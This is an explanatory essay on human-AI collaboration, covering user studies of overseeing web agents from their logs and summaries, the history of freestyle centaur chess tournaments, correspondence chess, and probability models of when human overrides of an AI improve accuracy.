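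Accepting a plan doesn't authorise every action in it. Magentic-UI's developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user before uploading a file and never asks before scrolling down a page. Clicking a button can have many different effects, so a language model decides case by case whether to ask.

Programmers and coding agents often share a repository. Version-control software such as Git gives each saved set of changes its own identifier and lets people compare or undo them. If the programmer and the agent separately change the same line, Git reports a conflict that somebody must resolve. But Git detects conflicts by comparing text, so it can miss conflicts in meaning. If the programmer changes a rule about keeping records in one file while the agent writes code in another that relies on the old rule, Git will combine both changes without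 reporting a conflict.

A repository also leaves out much of what a person is doing at a given moment. Yang and Ma (2026) point out in *CrabOS* that people mostly work through windows and menus, while an agent works from its conversation and saved memory. When a user says "continue editing this page", the agent may need a screenshot or a description to work out which page. Agent tools do keep task records. The task board in Hermes, for example, stores task dependencies and what has already run. But each tool keeps its records in its own way, and other programs can reach them only through that tool.

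CrabOS is an operating system that stores tasks, conversations, memories and the state of open apps as text that both people and agents can read. When a user turns a page in its PDF viewer, the system immediately saves the new position so that an agent can find it. It can log what people do in its apps as well as what agents do, so an agent taking over a job could look up what the person did last.

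This would remove a lot of copying and explaining, but existing programs need a new interface before they can take part. CrabOS also doesn't let agents run arbitrary system commands directly, because these could bypass its permission checks. Yang and Ma use case studies to compare CrabOS's design with other tools, but they haven't measured whether people or agents make fewer mistakes with it.

### What people miss in the record

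Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested whether people can use such records to find an agent's errors. They ran three studies of Magentic-UI with 12 people in each. Several of the researchers had helped build the system, which makes their rather discouraging results more believable.

In the first study, employees of a large technology company gave the agent three tasks at once and could follow its work through a written log, screenshots and a live view of the browser. Together, employee and agent got one of nine attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, five of ten when collecting tuna recipes, and ten of twelve when working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

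The only pizza error came from a conflict between the log and the cart in the browser. One participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two items. The website's cart determined what the restaurant would deliver, so the log should have been checked against it.

In the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price in six attempts and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Participants also complained that the log was long and repetitive. One said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back".

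The second study compared three kinds of shorter summary that might remedy this. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a text with citations linked each claim to a screenshot, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People looked at finished tasks and judged whether the answers were correct.

| Summary | Right judgements when the agent was wrong | Right judgements overall | Average time |
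|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The flowchart probably encouraged this, because a sensible series of steps can still contain a misread number. Participants praised the specification for including the assumptions, and one liked that it showed what the agent had failed to find. However, each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

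The researchers wrote these summaries by hand from the agent's log, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the summary did too. A program that summarises a log would often have nothing else to go on either, so even a careful summary can repeat the agent's mistakes. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes. But it would still have to choose between the aquarium's different daily prices, and the three participants who noticed these each wanted a different calculation.

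A record can also be accurate but omit the reason for a decision. Klein and colleagues describe a flight from Dallas to Miami whose dispatcher saw thunderstorms ahead and arranged a new route with the captain and air traffic control. The next control centre rejected the change and put the plane back on its original route. The captain agreed, assuming that the controllers knew about the storms. The dispatcher, who was looking after about 30 other planes, didn't know that the route was being reconsidered. The storms trapped the plane, and it circled until it ran low on fuel and the crew decided to fly through them. A version number would have shown the controllers that they were restoring an old plan, but they also needed to know why the plan had changed.

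Even when people have the relevant information, they may not use it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a benchmark called Collaborative Gym, in which communication errors occurred in 65 per cent of the cases with real users. For their third study, they built an interface around the specification that set out the requirements and assumptions explicitly. With it, people found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When people missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. These are rough estimates from 12 people, but they suggest that a clearer record can make people trust an agent more without making them better at catching its mistakes.

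## Did human–engine teams play better chess than engines alone?

In freestyle chess, players may use any engines, databases or helpers they like, or leave the whole game to an engine. A freestyle tournament can therefore set centaurs against unattended engines, which the León match never did. The largest freestyle tournaments were the eight PAL/CSS events of 2005 to 2008, sponsored by the PAL Group, an Abu Dhabi company, and played on a ChessBase server.

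### Two amateurs and three computers

The first event opened in May 2005 with a qualifying stage for 48 entrants. The entrant ZackS won it with 6 points out of 7, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Grandmasters with engines then joined the field for the main stage, which ZackS also won, with 6.5 out of 8. The nearest rival finished a full point behind in both stages, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

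In the final, ZackS beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2.5 to 1.5, although Dobrov had help from computers and a second strong player. Many people suspected that Kasparov was helping ZackS. Kasparov denied any involvement in *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (ChessBase, 2005), and joked that the rules would probably allow help from the devil.

ZackS was in fact two amateurs from New Hampshire. Steven Cramton coached soccer and ran the snowboarding programme at a school, and Zackary Stephen was a database administrator. They had US chess ratings of 1685 and about 1400, while some of their opponents' ratings were 1,000 points higher. Under the Elo system, which most chess ratings follow, a player who is *d* points stronger than the opponent can expect this score per game:

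*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Someone 1,000 points weaker than a grandmaster can therefore expect about one point in every 300 games without a computer.

The two men described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers, the slowest of them a 1.6 GHz Pentium. For each move they listed candidates, usually three or fewer, based on their experience of similar positions or on moves the engines agreed on. They then divided the analysis of these between them. When one of them found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8.

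Before the third game of the final, Stephen had also tested his and Cramton's chosen opening in hundreds of games on the server, and he had found White's 16th move in a recent correspondence game. When they played it, they had more time on their clock than at the start, because each move added 15 seconds, while Dobrov had used several minutes. On move 23, almost every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first. Cramton and Stephen played a queen move instead, because they thought Black would have to misplace his own queen to make progress. They won the game, the only one of the four that wasn't drawn.

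In very complicated positions, they often ran out of time before they could settle a question. Against one earlier opponent, they chose a bishop move that left them close to defeat. In the next game, they argued over a promising position and missed the best continuation.

### What one tournament can show

Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process had played better than a strong computer alone. He found it more remarkable that such a team had also played better than a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

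ZackS probably didn't win purely by luck. They scored 12.5 out of 15 across the first two stages, which corresponds to playing about 280 Elo points better than their opponents. The final is much weaker evidence, because if two equal teams draw 60 per cent of their games, one of them will still be ahead after four games about two times in three.

It's harder to say that their process was the reason. Stephen told ChessBase during the event that his main qualification was having played more than 10,000 engine games on the server. He was a weak chess player but may have been among the most experienced engine operators in the field. The two also knew which kinds of position each engine misjudged, and had prepared openings. Each of these advantages may have mattered more than how they divided up the analysis. One tournament can't separate these explanations, because the same two people had all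 the advantages at once.

The claim about strong computers alone rests largely on Hydra, a chess supercomputer that the PAL Group was developing. Two versions entered the first event, and most people expected them to reach the quarter-finals easily. A 16-processor version played without human help and scored 3.5 out of 8. A 32-processor version had human help and scored 4, but its operators had installed new software two days before the start and hadn't fully tested it. The unaided version did badly, but it played only eight games, and the version with human help and twice as many processors scored just half a point more.

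ZackS didn't repeat its success. Stephen missed the final of the second event in 2006, and in his last game there he let Shredder 9 play by itself, according to ChessBase's *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess*. In the main stage of the sixth event, in 2007, ZackS came 54th out of 112. Rivals may have learned to work in the same way, and better engines may have left fewer mistakes for a good process to correct. Either explanation would be compatible with Kasparov's claim, but would mean that the advantage he described lasted a year or two at most.

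### Engines in the later events

Unattended engines did much better in the second event. *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2006) reports that a team "driven by" Hydra won. Vasik Rajlich, a strong player, came second with the help of Rybka, an engine he had written. Rybka itself came third, playing unassisted under another entrant's name. These last two entries, which finished one place apart, come close to a direct comparison of the same engine with and without a skilled human.

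Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who wrote many of the reports on these events, also played in them. The second event had faster games, with 45 minutes per player plus five seconds a move, and half of the eight finalists were unattended engines. The organisers then planned to return to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move so that the humans could play a more constructive role. Later centaur victories therefore came under conditions that the organisers had chosen partly for that purpose.

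Results varied widely between events. Rajlich's team won the third event. Nickel reported that an engine player had shared first place with Rajlich in its main stage, while three unattended Rybkas were eliminated in the tie-breaks. A few months later, the same team failed to reach the final of the fourth event, according to Nickel in *Fall of Favourites at 4th PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. Nickel reported in *Xakru is the new Freestyle Champion* that two Czech centaur players won it after only just qualifying, in tenth place.

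By the sixth event, about half the entrants let an engine play automatically. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) lists the ten players who qualified for the final, and five of them were engine-only. So having a human at the board made no visible difference to the chance of qualifying. One of the five players Nickel counted as centaurs had time to play only two of his games as one.

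"Mission Control", a copy of Rybka running unaided on 32 processors, won this stage with five wins and three draws. Nickel played it in the fifth round and found it confusing not to know whether he was facing an engine or a centaur. He predicted that it would have a harder time in the final, where everyone could prepare for it. Nickel (2007) reported in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that Mission Control came sixth in the final and that Rajlich won again, this time with his wife Iweta, an expert on one of the main openings.

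Even "unaided" machines had some human help, so these tournaments compared people who helped an engine during the game with people who helped only beforehand. Mission Control's owner, Sujay Jagannathan, credited its improvement since the previous event partly to a better-prepared opening book, the stored list of moves that an engine plays before it starts calculating. He also mentioned faster processors, fewer bugs and luck.

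### Judging the moves instead of the results

A tournament gives each team only a few results, but every game contains dozens of moves. Kenneth Regan, who studies computer chess, analysed these moves in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013, to evaluate games from the PAL/CSS events and games between computers from the same years. No team could have copied Stockfish 4's moves, because only an ancestor of the program existed in 2008. An earlier version of his study used Rybka for the evaluation, which may have favoured the many teams that had played with Rybka.

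Regan compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by computers. When he ranked them by how often the player chose the same move as Stockfish, freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places and 85 of the top 100. But when he ranked them by how much worse the moves were, on average, than Stockfish's choices, freestyle entrants took slightly fewer than half of the top places.

Ranking players by match rate can give a different order from ranking them by average error, because a move that differs from the engine's choice may be almost as good or may lose the game. For example, a player who matches Stockfish on nine moves out of ten and loses the value of 0.5 pawns on the tenth has an average error of 0.05 pawns per move. A player who matches on only six, but loses 0.05 pawns on each of the other four, has an average error of 0.02.

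Average error is probably more closely related to winning, so the study doesn't show that freestyle teams were stronger. But the comparison may be unfair to them, because the computers' lead on this measure came mainly from a series of long test matches between engines, in which each side had two hours for its first 40 moves. Freestyle players had 45 to 90 minutes for a game, plus 5 to 30 seconds a move.

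Regan's freestyle group also mixed centaurs with unattended engines, because he used the entire set of PAL/CSS tournaments, where many entrants let an engine play alone. This would make any difference between centaurs and engines look smaller than it was.

### The 2014 Freestyle Battle

By 2013 some people thought that humans no longer helped engines play better chess. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) lists ways a human could improve on an engine, according to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written about freestyle chess in a book. A human could tell the engine which lines to ignore, look harder at positions where different engines disagreed, manage the clock, and set traps for an opponent whose opening book was known. Most of these had become harder as engines improved. On a computer chess forum, some players said that humans no longer added anything in 90-minute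 games but still did when they had a day for each move.

A tournament that began the following February, the Freestyle Battle 2014, tested the first half of this. Thirty invited players each played every other player once, with 90 minutes each plus 15 seconds a move. Before every round, they chose whether to play as a centaur or leave the game to an engine. Sixteen always played as centaurs, and nine others usually did but used an engine when they were busy. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led unattended engines by 53.5 points to 42.5 in the games between them, according to the results in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014). The table below shows the centaurs' record with each colour, calculated from Nickel's figures.

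| Centaurs played | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Either colour | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

A score of 56 per cent corresponds to an advantage of about 40 Elo points. With this many draws, the standard error of the score, the typical amount chance moves it, is about 3.1 percentage points. The centaurs scored 5.7 percentage points above even, or about 1.8 standard errors. If centaurs and engines had been equally strong, one side or the other would have led by at least this much about 7 per cent of the time.

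The centaurs also had White more often, which helped them because White moves first. If we weight their scores with White and Black equally, they get 54 per cent, which is worth about 30 Elo points and is only 1.5 standard errors from equality. That standard error may be too small, because it treats the 96 games as independent even though the same few engines played in most of them.

Nickel noticed that 20 of the centaurs' 24 wins came with White, and inferred that their advantage lay mainly in exploiting the opening. This may be right, but 9 of the engines' 13 wins also came with White. The centaurs' higher score with White, 65 per cent against the engines' 56, is stronger evidence.

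The centaurs' results also depended on the strength of the opposition. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi used a private engine called Cryptic on powerful hardware, and in 30 games against centaurs it won four, lost four and drew the rest. The centaurs' whole lead came from the other 66 games, in which they scored 58 per cent. Most of these were against versions of Stockfish, and some were against Houdini, which lost five games and won none. Many centaurs ran two computers, so some of their advantage over these engines may have come from extra hardware.

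Some of the wins do show a person contributing something that an engine lacked. Alvin Alcala, who finished second, worked alone and rented much of his computing power. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (Ang, 2014) describes how he prepared for one opponent, an engine playing automatically, by studying how another centaur had beaten it. He expected the engine to play the same opening, the French Defence. He steered the game into the kind of blocked position he thought engines usually misplayed, slowly moved his pieces to better squares behind the pawns, and won. Althöfer had noticed the same weakness in chess computers in 1985.

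Ang concluded from this that a human with a machine would still beat a machine "anytime". But the centaurs hadn't won most of their games against machines. Alcala's approach also depended on the engine being predictable, and an operator could have made the engine less predictable by varying its opening book.

In another game, between two centaurs, the person playing Black could have won with a queen check. Several engines rated the check as no better than a draw, and he trusted them and exchanged queens instead. His opponent's engine had meanwhile identified the check as strong. In later tests, Houdini took 80 minutes to suggest it and Stockfish took three minutes. But after a tester entered the check and the obvious moves that followed, Stockfish found the winning idea, a rook sacrifice, in about half a minute. The player could have added a great deal just by making an engine search further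 down that one line.

People also lost points in ways that no engine would. Juan Molina, one of the players, reviewed the tournament in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014) and picked out 15 games that he thought gave a false picture of the players' strength. Two involved engine bugs, and in seven others somebody let the mouse slip or entered the wrong move, in one case allowing immediate checkmate. These slips tell us little about human judgement in chess, but anyone deciding whether to put a person in charge of an engine would have to count them.

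The final standings of the 2014 Freestyle Battle don't show whether centaurs played better than engines alone, because they rank players by total score and don't separate the games played as centaurs from those left to an engine. Intagrand, an English-led team of four, won with 20.5 points from 29 games, a point ahead of Alcala, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

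In a later tournament on the same server, in 2017, the best centaurs and engines scored almost the same. Molina, posting as Ozymandias, gave performance figures in the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* (Ozymandias and Steamhammer, 2017). After 20 games the leaders, Zor and Soloman, both listed as engines in the server's records, had 11.5 points each, and the best centaurs had 11. Earlier in the event Molina put the draw rate at 89 per cent, and he thought Zor was ahead mainly because it had met two much weaker opponents. He also found eight games in which the records had confused centaurs with engines. The gaps are too small and the labels too unreliable to show which side was stronger, but a 40-point advantage for centaurs had not grown.

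### Correspondence chess up to 2026

Correspondence chess should suit people best if they need time to improve on an engine, because players have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation, which runs the world championship, allows engines. Jon Edwards won the 32nd championship and wrote about it in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023).

Edwards gives examples of how he used to beat players who had engines. In one game he reached a position where a published opening book recommended castling. Engines also ranked castling first, because it left White a pawn up. But the resulting endgame was a draw, since Black could block the dark squares and keep White from getting through. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he won more than 50 moves later. The engines of the time couldn't search far enough ahead to tell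 the two endgames apart.

Edwards believes this changed within about two years, when engines began to use neural networks, which learn from large numbers of examples how to evaluate positions. In an early world championship, the winner had 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won his championship with two wins and no losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. He reports that strong correspondence events now regularly end without a single win.

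His most ambitious game in that final was against Sergey Osipov. Edwards planned to make Black advance one of its pawns, which would weaken Black's position enough for an attack. By his count, he spent 37 moves getting the pawn to advance one square. He thought he could force it one square further, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed Osipov to claim a draw. Edwards tried something else, and the game was still drawn. He describes the plan as beyond the engines' horizon. If he is right, a human contributed to the game, but this did not affect the result.

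Since then wins have become even rarer. The 34th final began in December 2024. By 23 August 2026, 54 per cent of its games had finished and all of them were draws, as Tani (2026) noted with regret in the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. The unfinished games may be more likely to produce a winner, because players can agree an early draw in a quiet game while a sharp one continues. Even so, entries for the championship's preliminary round rose by 23 per cent in 2026.

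### What a fair match would look like

As in León, these correspondence games compare one centaur with another rather than with an engine alone, so the draws don't show whether the human still matters. The players would be equal if each person added 100 Elo points to the engine, and also if neither added anything.

Draws can hide the human's contribution in another way. Chess is probably a draw if both sides play well enough, so once an engine is good enough not to lose, better moves by its opponent don't earn more points. A centaur could then find stronger moves than the engine alone and still draw every game against it.

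A match that measured the human's contribution would set a centaur against its own engine playing alone, with the same computer, opening book and time for each side. If the person could consult three engines, the unattended side should have all three and a program that chooses between them, or the match would partly measure the value of extra engines. To reduce draws without favouring either player, the games would start from positions that slightly favour one colour, and each position would be played twice with colours swapped.

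The organisers would also have to decide whether the person may know in advance which engine they will face. Alcala's win depended on knowing, and Mission Control did better before people could prepare for it. Preparing for a particular opponent is a skill, but a different one from finding better moves, so it would be best to play some games with advance knowledge and some without.

Such a match would need to be long. If the human adds 10 Elo points and 90 per cent of the games are draws, the centaur would win six or seven games in every hundred and lose three or four. Its expected lead would reach two standard errors only after about 480 games. Nickel's 96 games could have revealed only a much larger advantage, which is one reason researchers have turned to simulated chess teams.

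An easier test would use Regan's method and look at individual moves. Each time the person rejected the engine's first choice, somebody would record both moves, and a later, stronger engine would evaluate which was better. Cramton and Stephen's queen move on move 23 would be one entry. The test would work even if every game were drawn, and it would also count the times the person chose a worse move. It could still undervalue a plan like the one Edwards tried against Osipov, if the later engine couldn't calculate 50 moves ahead either.

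## How can a weaker partner improve a stronger one?

A chess player much weaker than an engine can still improve its play if he corrects some of its mistakes and otherwise accepts its moves. How well he must judge when to overrule it depends on how often each partner is right, and we can calculate this for simple questions.

### When overriding the machine pays

Suppose a human and a machine answer the same yes/no questions. The human is right with probability *h* and the machine with probability *m*. For now, assume their errors are independent, so that knowing whether one is right doesn't change the probability that the other is right.

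When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the team needs a selection rule to decide whose answer to follow. Under this rule, the team follows the machine unless the human overrides it. The human does so in a share *t* of the cases where only the human is right, and in a share *f* of the cases where only the machine is right. The team's accuracy is then:

*T* = *hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*t* + *m*(1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)

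The three terms are the questions both get right, the good overrides, and the questions where only the machine is right and the human lets its answer stand. Subtracting the machine's own accuracy gives:

*T* − *m* = *h*(1 − *m*)*t* − *m*(1 − *h*)*f*

So the team beats the machine when *h*(1 − *m*)*t* is greater than *m*(1 − *h*)*f*, meaning the human makes more good overrides than bad ones. If *h* is 0.7 and *m* is 0.9, *t* must be at least 3.9 times *f*. If *m* rises to 0.99, *t* must be about 42 times *f*.

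The table shows the results over 1,000 questions if the human overrides the machine in 60 per cent of the cases where only the human is right and in 10 per cent of the cases where only the machine is right.

| | Machine right 90% of the time | Machine right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | 693 |
| Only the human right | 70 | 7 |
| Only the machine right | 270 | 297 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 3 |
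| Good overrides | 42 | 4 |
| Bad overrides | 27 | 30 |
| Team's right answers | 915 | about 965 |

The human gains the team 15 correct answers with the first machine but loses it about 25 with the second, despite being no worse at the task. When human and machine disagree, the human is right about 21 per cent of the time with the first machine and 2 per cent with the second. The possible gain is also smaller with the second machine, because a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would raise its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 7 for the first.

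People often fail this test with much weaker machines. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI's advice was correct 75 per cent of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent. As a result, they were right at most 64 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if they had always followed the advice. The experiment presented the advice in four ways, which changed how often people followed it but not how well they told good advice from bad.

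### When both make the same mistakes

Independent errors are a generous assumption, because a question that is hard for a person is often hard for a machine too. Let *κ* be the amount by which the chance that both are right exceeds *hm*. The cases where only the human is right and the cases where only the machine is right then both shrink by *κ*, and the condition becomes:

(*h*(1 − *m*) − *κ*)*t* > (*m*(1 − *h*) − *κ*)*f*

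With *h* at 0.7, *m* at 0.9 and *κ* at 0.05, only the human is right on 2 per cent of questions and only the machine on 22 per cent, so *t* must be 11 times *f* instead of 3.9 times. If *κ* reaches 0.07, the human is never right when the machine is wrong, and no selection rule can help. Partners who tend to fail on different questions have a negative *κ*, which makes synergy easier, but in this example the required ratio of *t* to *f* can't fall below 3.

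Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how much human and AI errors overlap on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. The model GPT-5-mini answered 68.9 per cent of the questions correctly, and the majority answer of a few people recruited online was correct on 49.9 per cent. If the errors had been independent, the people would have been right and the model wrong on about 15.5 per cent of questions, but the actual figure was 8.9 per cent.

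Part of the shortfall comes from pooling easy and hard sets of questions. Given the accuracies Xu and colleagues report for each set, the figure would be about 12 per cent if errors were independent within sets. The remaining shortfall suggests that people and the model also struggled with the same questions within a set.

A perfect selection rule would still have raised accuracy from 68.9 to almost 78 per cent. Xu and colleagues tried several rules that sent a question to the people when the model's confidence was low, and some of these also required the people to be confident. The best of these gained 0.4 points, but the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero. The model was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception questions its confidence was no better than chance at identifying wrong answers.

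The selection rule matters more in Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026). *Beyond AI advice* analysed ten sets of human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. On average, only the person was right in 13 per cent of cases and only the AI in 21 per cent, so *t* needed to be about 1.6 times *f*.

When people answered first and then saw the AI's advice, they mostly stuck to their own answer. They kept it in 80 per cent of the cases where only they were right (*t*) and in 66 per cent of those where only the AI was right (*f*), so *t* was only 1.2 times *f*. Compared with the AI alone, their good overrides gained 10.4 points and their bad ones lost 13.9.

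Berger and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a second person, who had seen neither answer, settled each disagreement. The second person sided with the first in 47 per cent of cases where only the first person was right and 29 per cent of cases where only the AI was right. On these averages, the ratio is almost exactly what the team needs to match the AI alone. The team also did better than people advised by the AI in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points overall, although it needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

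The second person agreed with most of the AI's errors. The advantage came from having no earlier answer to defend.

### A manager for Maia and Leela

A chess game is harder to analyse than a list of yes/no questions, because the value of a move depends on who plays the moves after it. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) studied selection rules in chess using teams made up entirely of programs. Maia, a neural network trained to imitate human players from their games, took the human's part. The version used plays like a strong amateur, with a rating of 1900. Its partner was Leela, a network that learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. Neither program searched through possible continuations.

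On every turn, Maia and Leela each proposed a move. If they agreed, the team played it. Otherwise, a "manager" picked one of the two. This is almost the same as Althöfer's triple brain, with a program as the coordinator. The team played 1,000 games against the engine Stockfish, taking each side of 500 opening positions once.

| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
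| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team with a strong engine as manager, shallowest search | 0.48 |
| Team with the same engine as manager, deeper search | up to 0.50 |
| Team with a manager trained on game outcomes | 0.54 |
| Team with a near-ideal manager | 0.80 |

Picking between the two partners at random gave a score between theirs, so variety alone didn't help. But every informed manager produced synergy. By the Elo formula, raising the score from 0.40 to 0.54 corresponds to a gain of about 100 points, and raising it from 0.40 to 0.80 corresponds to about 310.

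The strong engine, a later version of Stockfish, evaluated both proposed moves and picked the one it rated higher. At its deepest setting it would have scored 0.94 playing its own moves, but as a manager it scored only about 0.50. It provided almost all of its benefit to the team even at its shallowest setting.

Shoresh and Loewenstein think this is probably a case of the "curse of knowledge", in which an expert overestimates what less able people can do. The engine rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, even though Maia and Leela would propose the later moves.

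Suppose a knight sacrifice would give the engine a 90 per cent chance of winning if it played on alone, while a quiet move would give it 70 per cent. If Maia and Leela were likely to miss the follow-up, the team's chances might be 40 per cent after the sacrifice and 55 per cent after the quiet move. The engine would still choose the sacrifice, although the quiet move is better for the team. If no moves followed the decision, an expert that chose this way would be the best possible manager.

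The trained manager learned from the team's own games. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed in a training game, the researchers played the game out once with each move, letting the current version of the manager settle later disagreements. They then used the results to train the next version. The manager, also a neural network, saw only the position, not the two proposed moves, so it had to learn which partner to rely on in which kind of position.

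The network also learned some chess. It gave more weight to occupied squares than to empty ones, and more to pieces under attack than to others, though nobody had shown it how pieces move. It gave no extra weight to the squares involved in Maia's or Leela's moves, which suggests that it wasn't predicting and evaluating those moves.

Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for a simple description of what the manager had learned, using features such as the number of pieces left or the freedom of the king, but no single feature explained much. A second network that used only these features still scored 0.47, but a simple weighted sum of them chose the same partner every time. A human player would therefore have trouble turning the manager's knowledge into advice like "trust the engine in open positions".

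The trained manager had also trained with these two partners against this opponent, while the engine had no experience with any of them. Some of the manager's lead may therefore come from having learned the opponent's weaknesses, which is unrelated to the curse of knowledge.

The near-ideal manager had even more information. For each proposed move, it played the game to the end with the stronger partner's moves and the opponent's real replies, then picked the move with the better result. Its score shows that Maia and Leela proposed enough good moves between them to beat this opponent easily. But no manager can see the opponent's replies in advance in a real game, so a person shouldn't expect to get close to 0.80.

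In a second set of experiments, Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia the same and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela, raising the opponent's strength to match. With the weakest of these, both managers still beat Leela alone, though the expert now did better than the trained manager. With the two stronger Leelas, neither manager produced synergy. The near-ideal manager still produced it in every team, while rarely choosing Maia's move. So Maia could still contribute, but in so few positions that the other managers couldn't find them. The yes/no example had the same difficulty, as the human knew better than the second machine on only 7 questions in 1,000.

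### What a simulation without people leaves out

Maia is a reasonable stand-in for a human choosing moves. It correctly predicts a human player's move more than half the time, and like people it favours captures and checks. But it only proposed one move at a time, and couldn't direct its partner's analysis or prepare for an opponent as the freestyle players did.

The simulation also separates the proposer from the manager. A human in a centaur is usually both, so when they disagree with the AI, they have to judge their own proposal against the AI's. The simulated managers had no reason to prefer Maia's moves, whereas the people in Berger and colleagues' data clearly preferred their own answers.

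Real partners can also reach an answer that neither had at first. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered questions together. The people alone got slightly more than a third of the questions right, and a randomly chosen AI got a little over half. Always picking the best AI on the team for each question would have got about three quarters right, but the teams got 81.7 per cent. People sometimes revised their answers using what the AIs had written, which a manager choosing between two fixed moves can't do.

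### Hearing the same evidence twice

A person may also misjudge how much an AI's answer adds to what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much this can matter. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 per cent of the people who have it, and 1 per cent of those who don't. If only one of them assesses a patient, a flag means a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the chance is 83 per cent, which is high enough to justify it.

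Now suppose the AI only repeats what the doctor saw in the same scan. Its flag adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5 per cent. A doctor who doesn't realise this will think it is 83 per cent and may treat a healthy patient. Psychologists and economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

The same group at MIT and Northwestern University developed the idea further in a study that MIT publicised on 30 November 2026. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, treat each partner's knowledge as a collection of clues. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. Each partner sums up its clues as a number, *ℓ*(H) for the human and *ℓ*(A) for the AI, which is positive if the clues favour "yes" and larger if they are stronger. A person who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of:

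*ℓ*(H) + *β* *ℓ*(A)

Here *β* is the person's trust in the AI, where 1 means taking the AI's evidence at face value. This sum double-counts clues that both partners have, so they can outweigh clues that only the human has. A fully rational person would adjust for the overlap and never do worse with the AI than alone.

Kong and colleagues proved that the AI can reduce the accuracy of someone who ignores the overlap only if *λ* is greater than 1 − *β*/2. For a person who is right 70 per cent of the time and trusts the AI fully, their formulas imply that at an overlap of 0.9 the team beats both partners only if the AI is right between about 68 and 71 per cent of the time. Below that range the person does better alone, and above it the AI does. At an overlap of 0.5, the team beats both partners with any AI that is right no more than about 75 per cent of the time.

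Distrust can therefore protect people. Someone who gives the AI half the weight it deserves is at risk only when the overlap is above 0.75, rather than 0.5. But distrust also wastes a good AI's evidence, so an improving AI overtakes the team sooner.

In the model, someone who ignores the overlap may do worse than one of the partners would alone, but never worse than both. The press release, WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, goes further than the theorem by describing a team with high overlap as doing worse than either partner would alone.

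To test the model, Kong and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment called ChatBench, in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person first gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw a response from one of two AI models and gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of first and final answers from 315 people.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
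|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Person with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Estimated overlap | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Across both groups, people were right 61.2 per cent of the time alone and 82.4 per cent with an AI, a large augmentation. But people working with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone, and the difference between people working with Llama, a smaller and weaker model, and Llama alone was too small to count as synergy.

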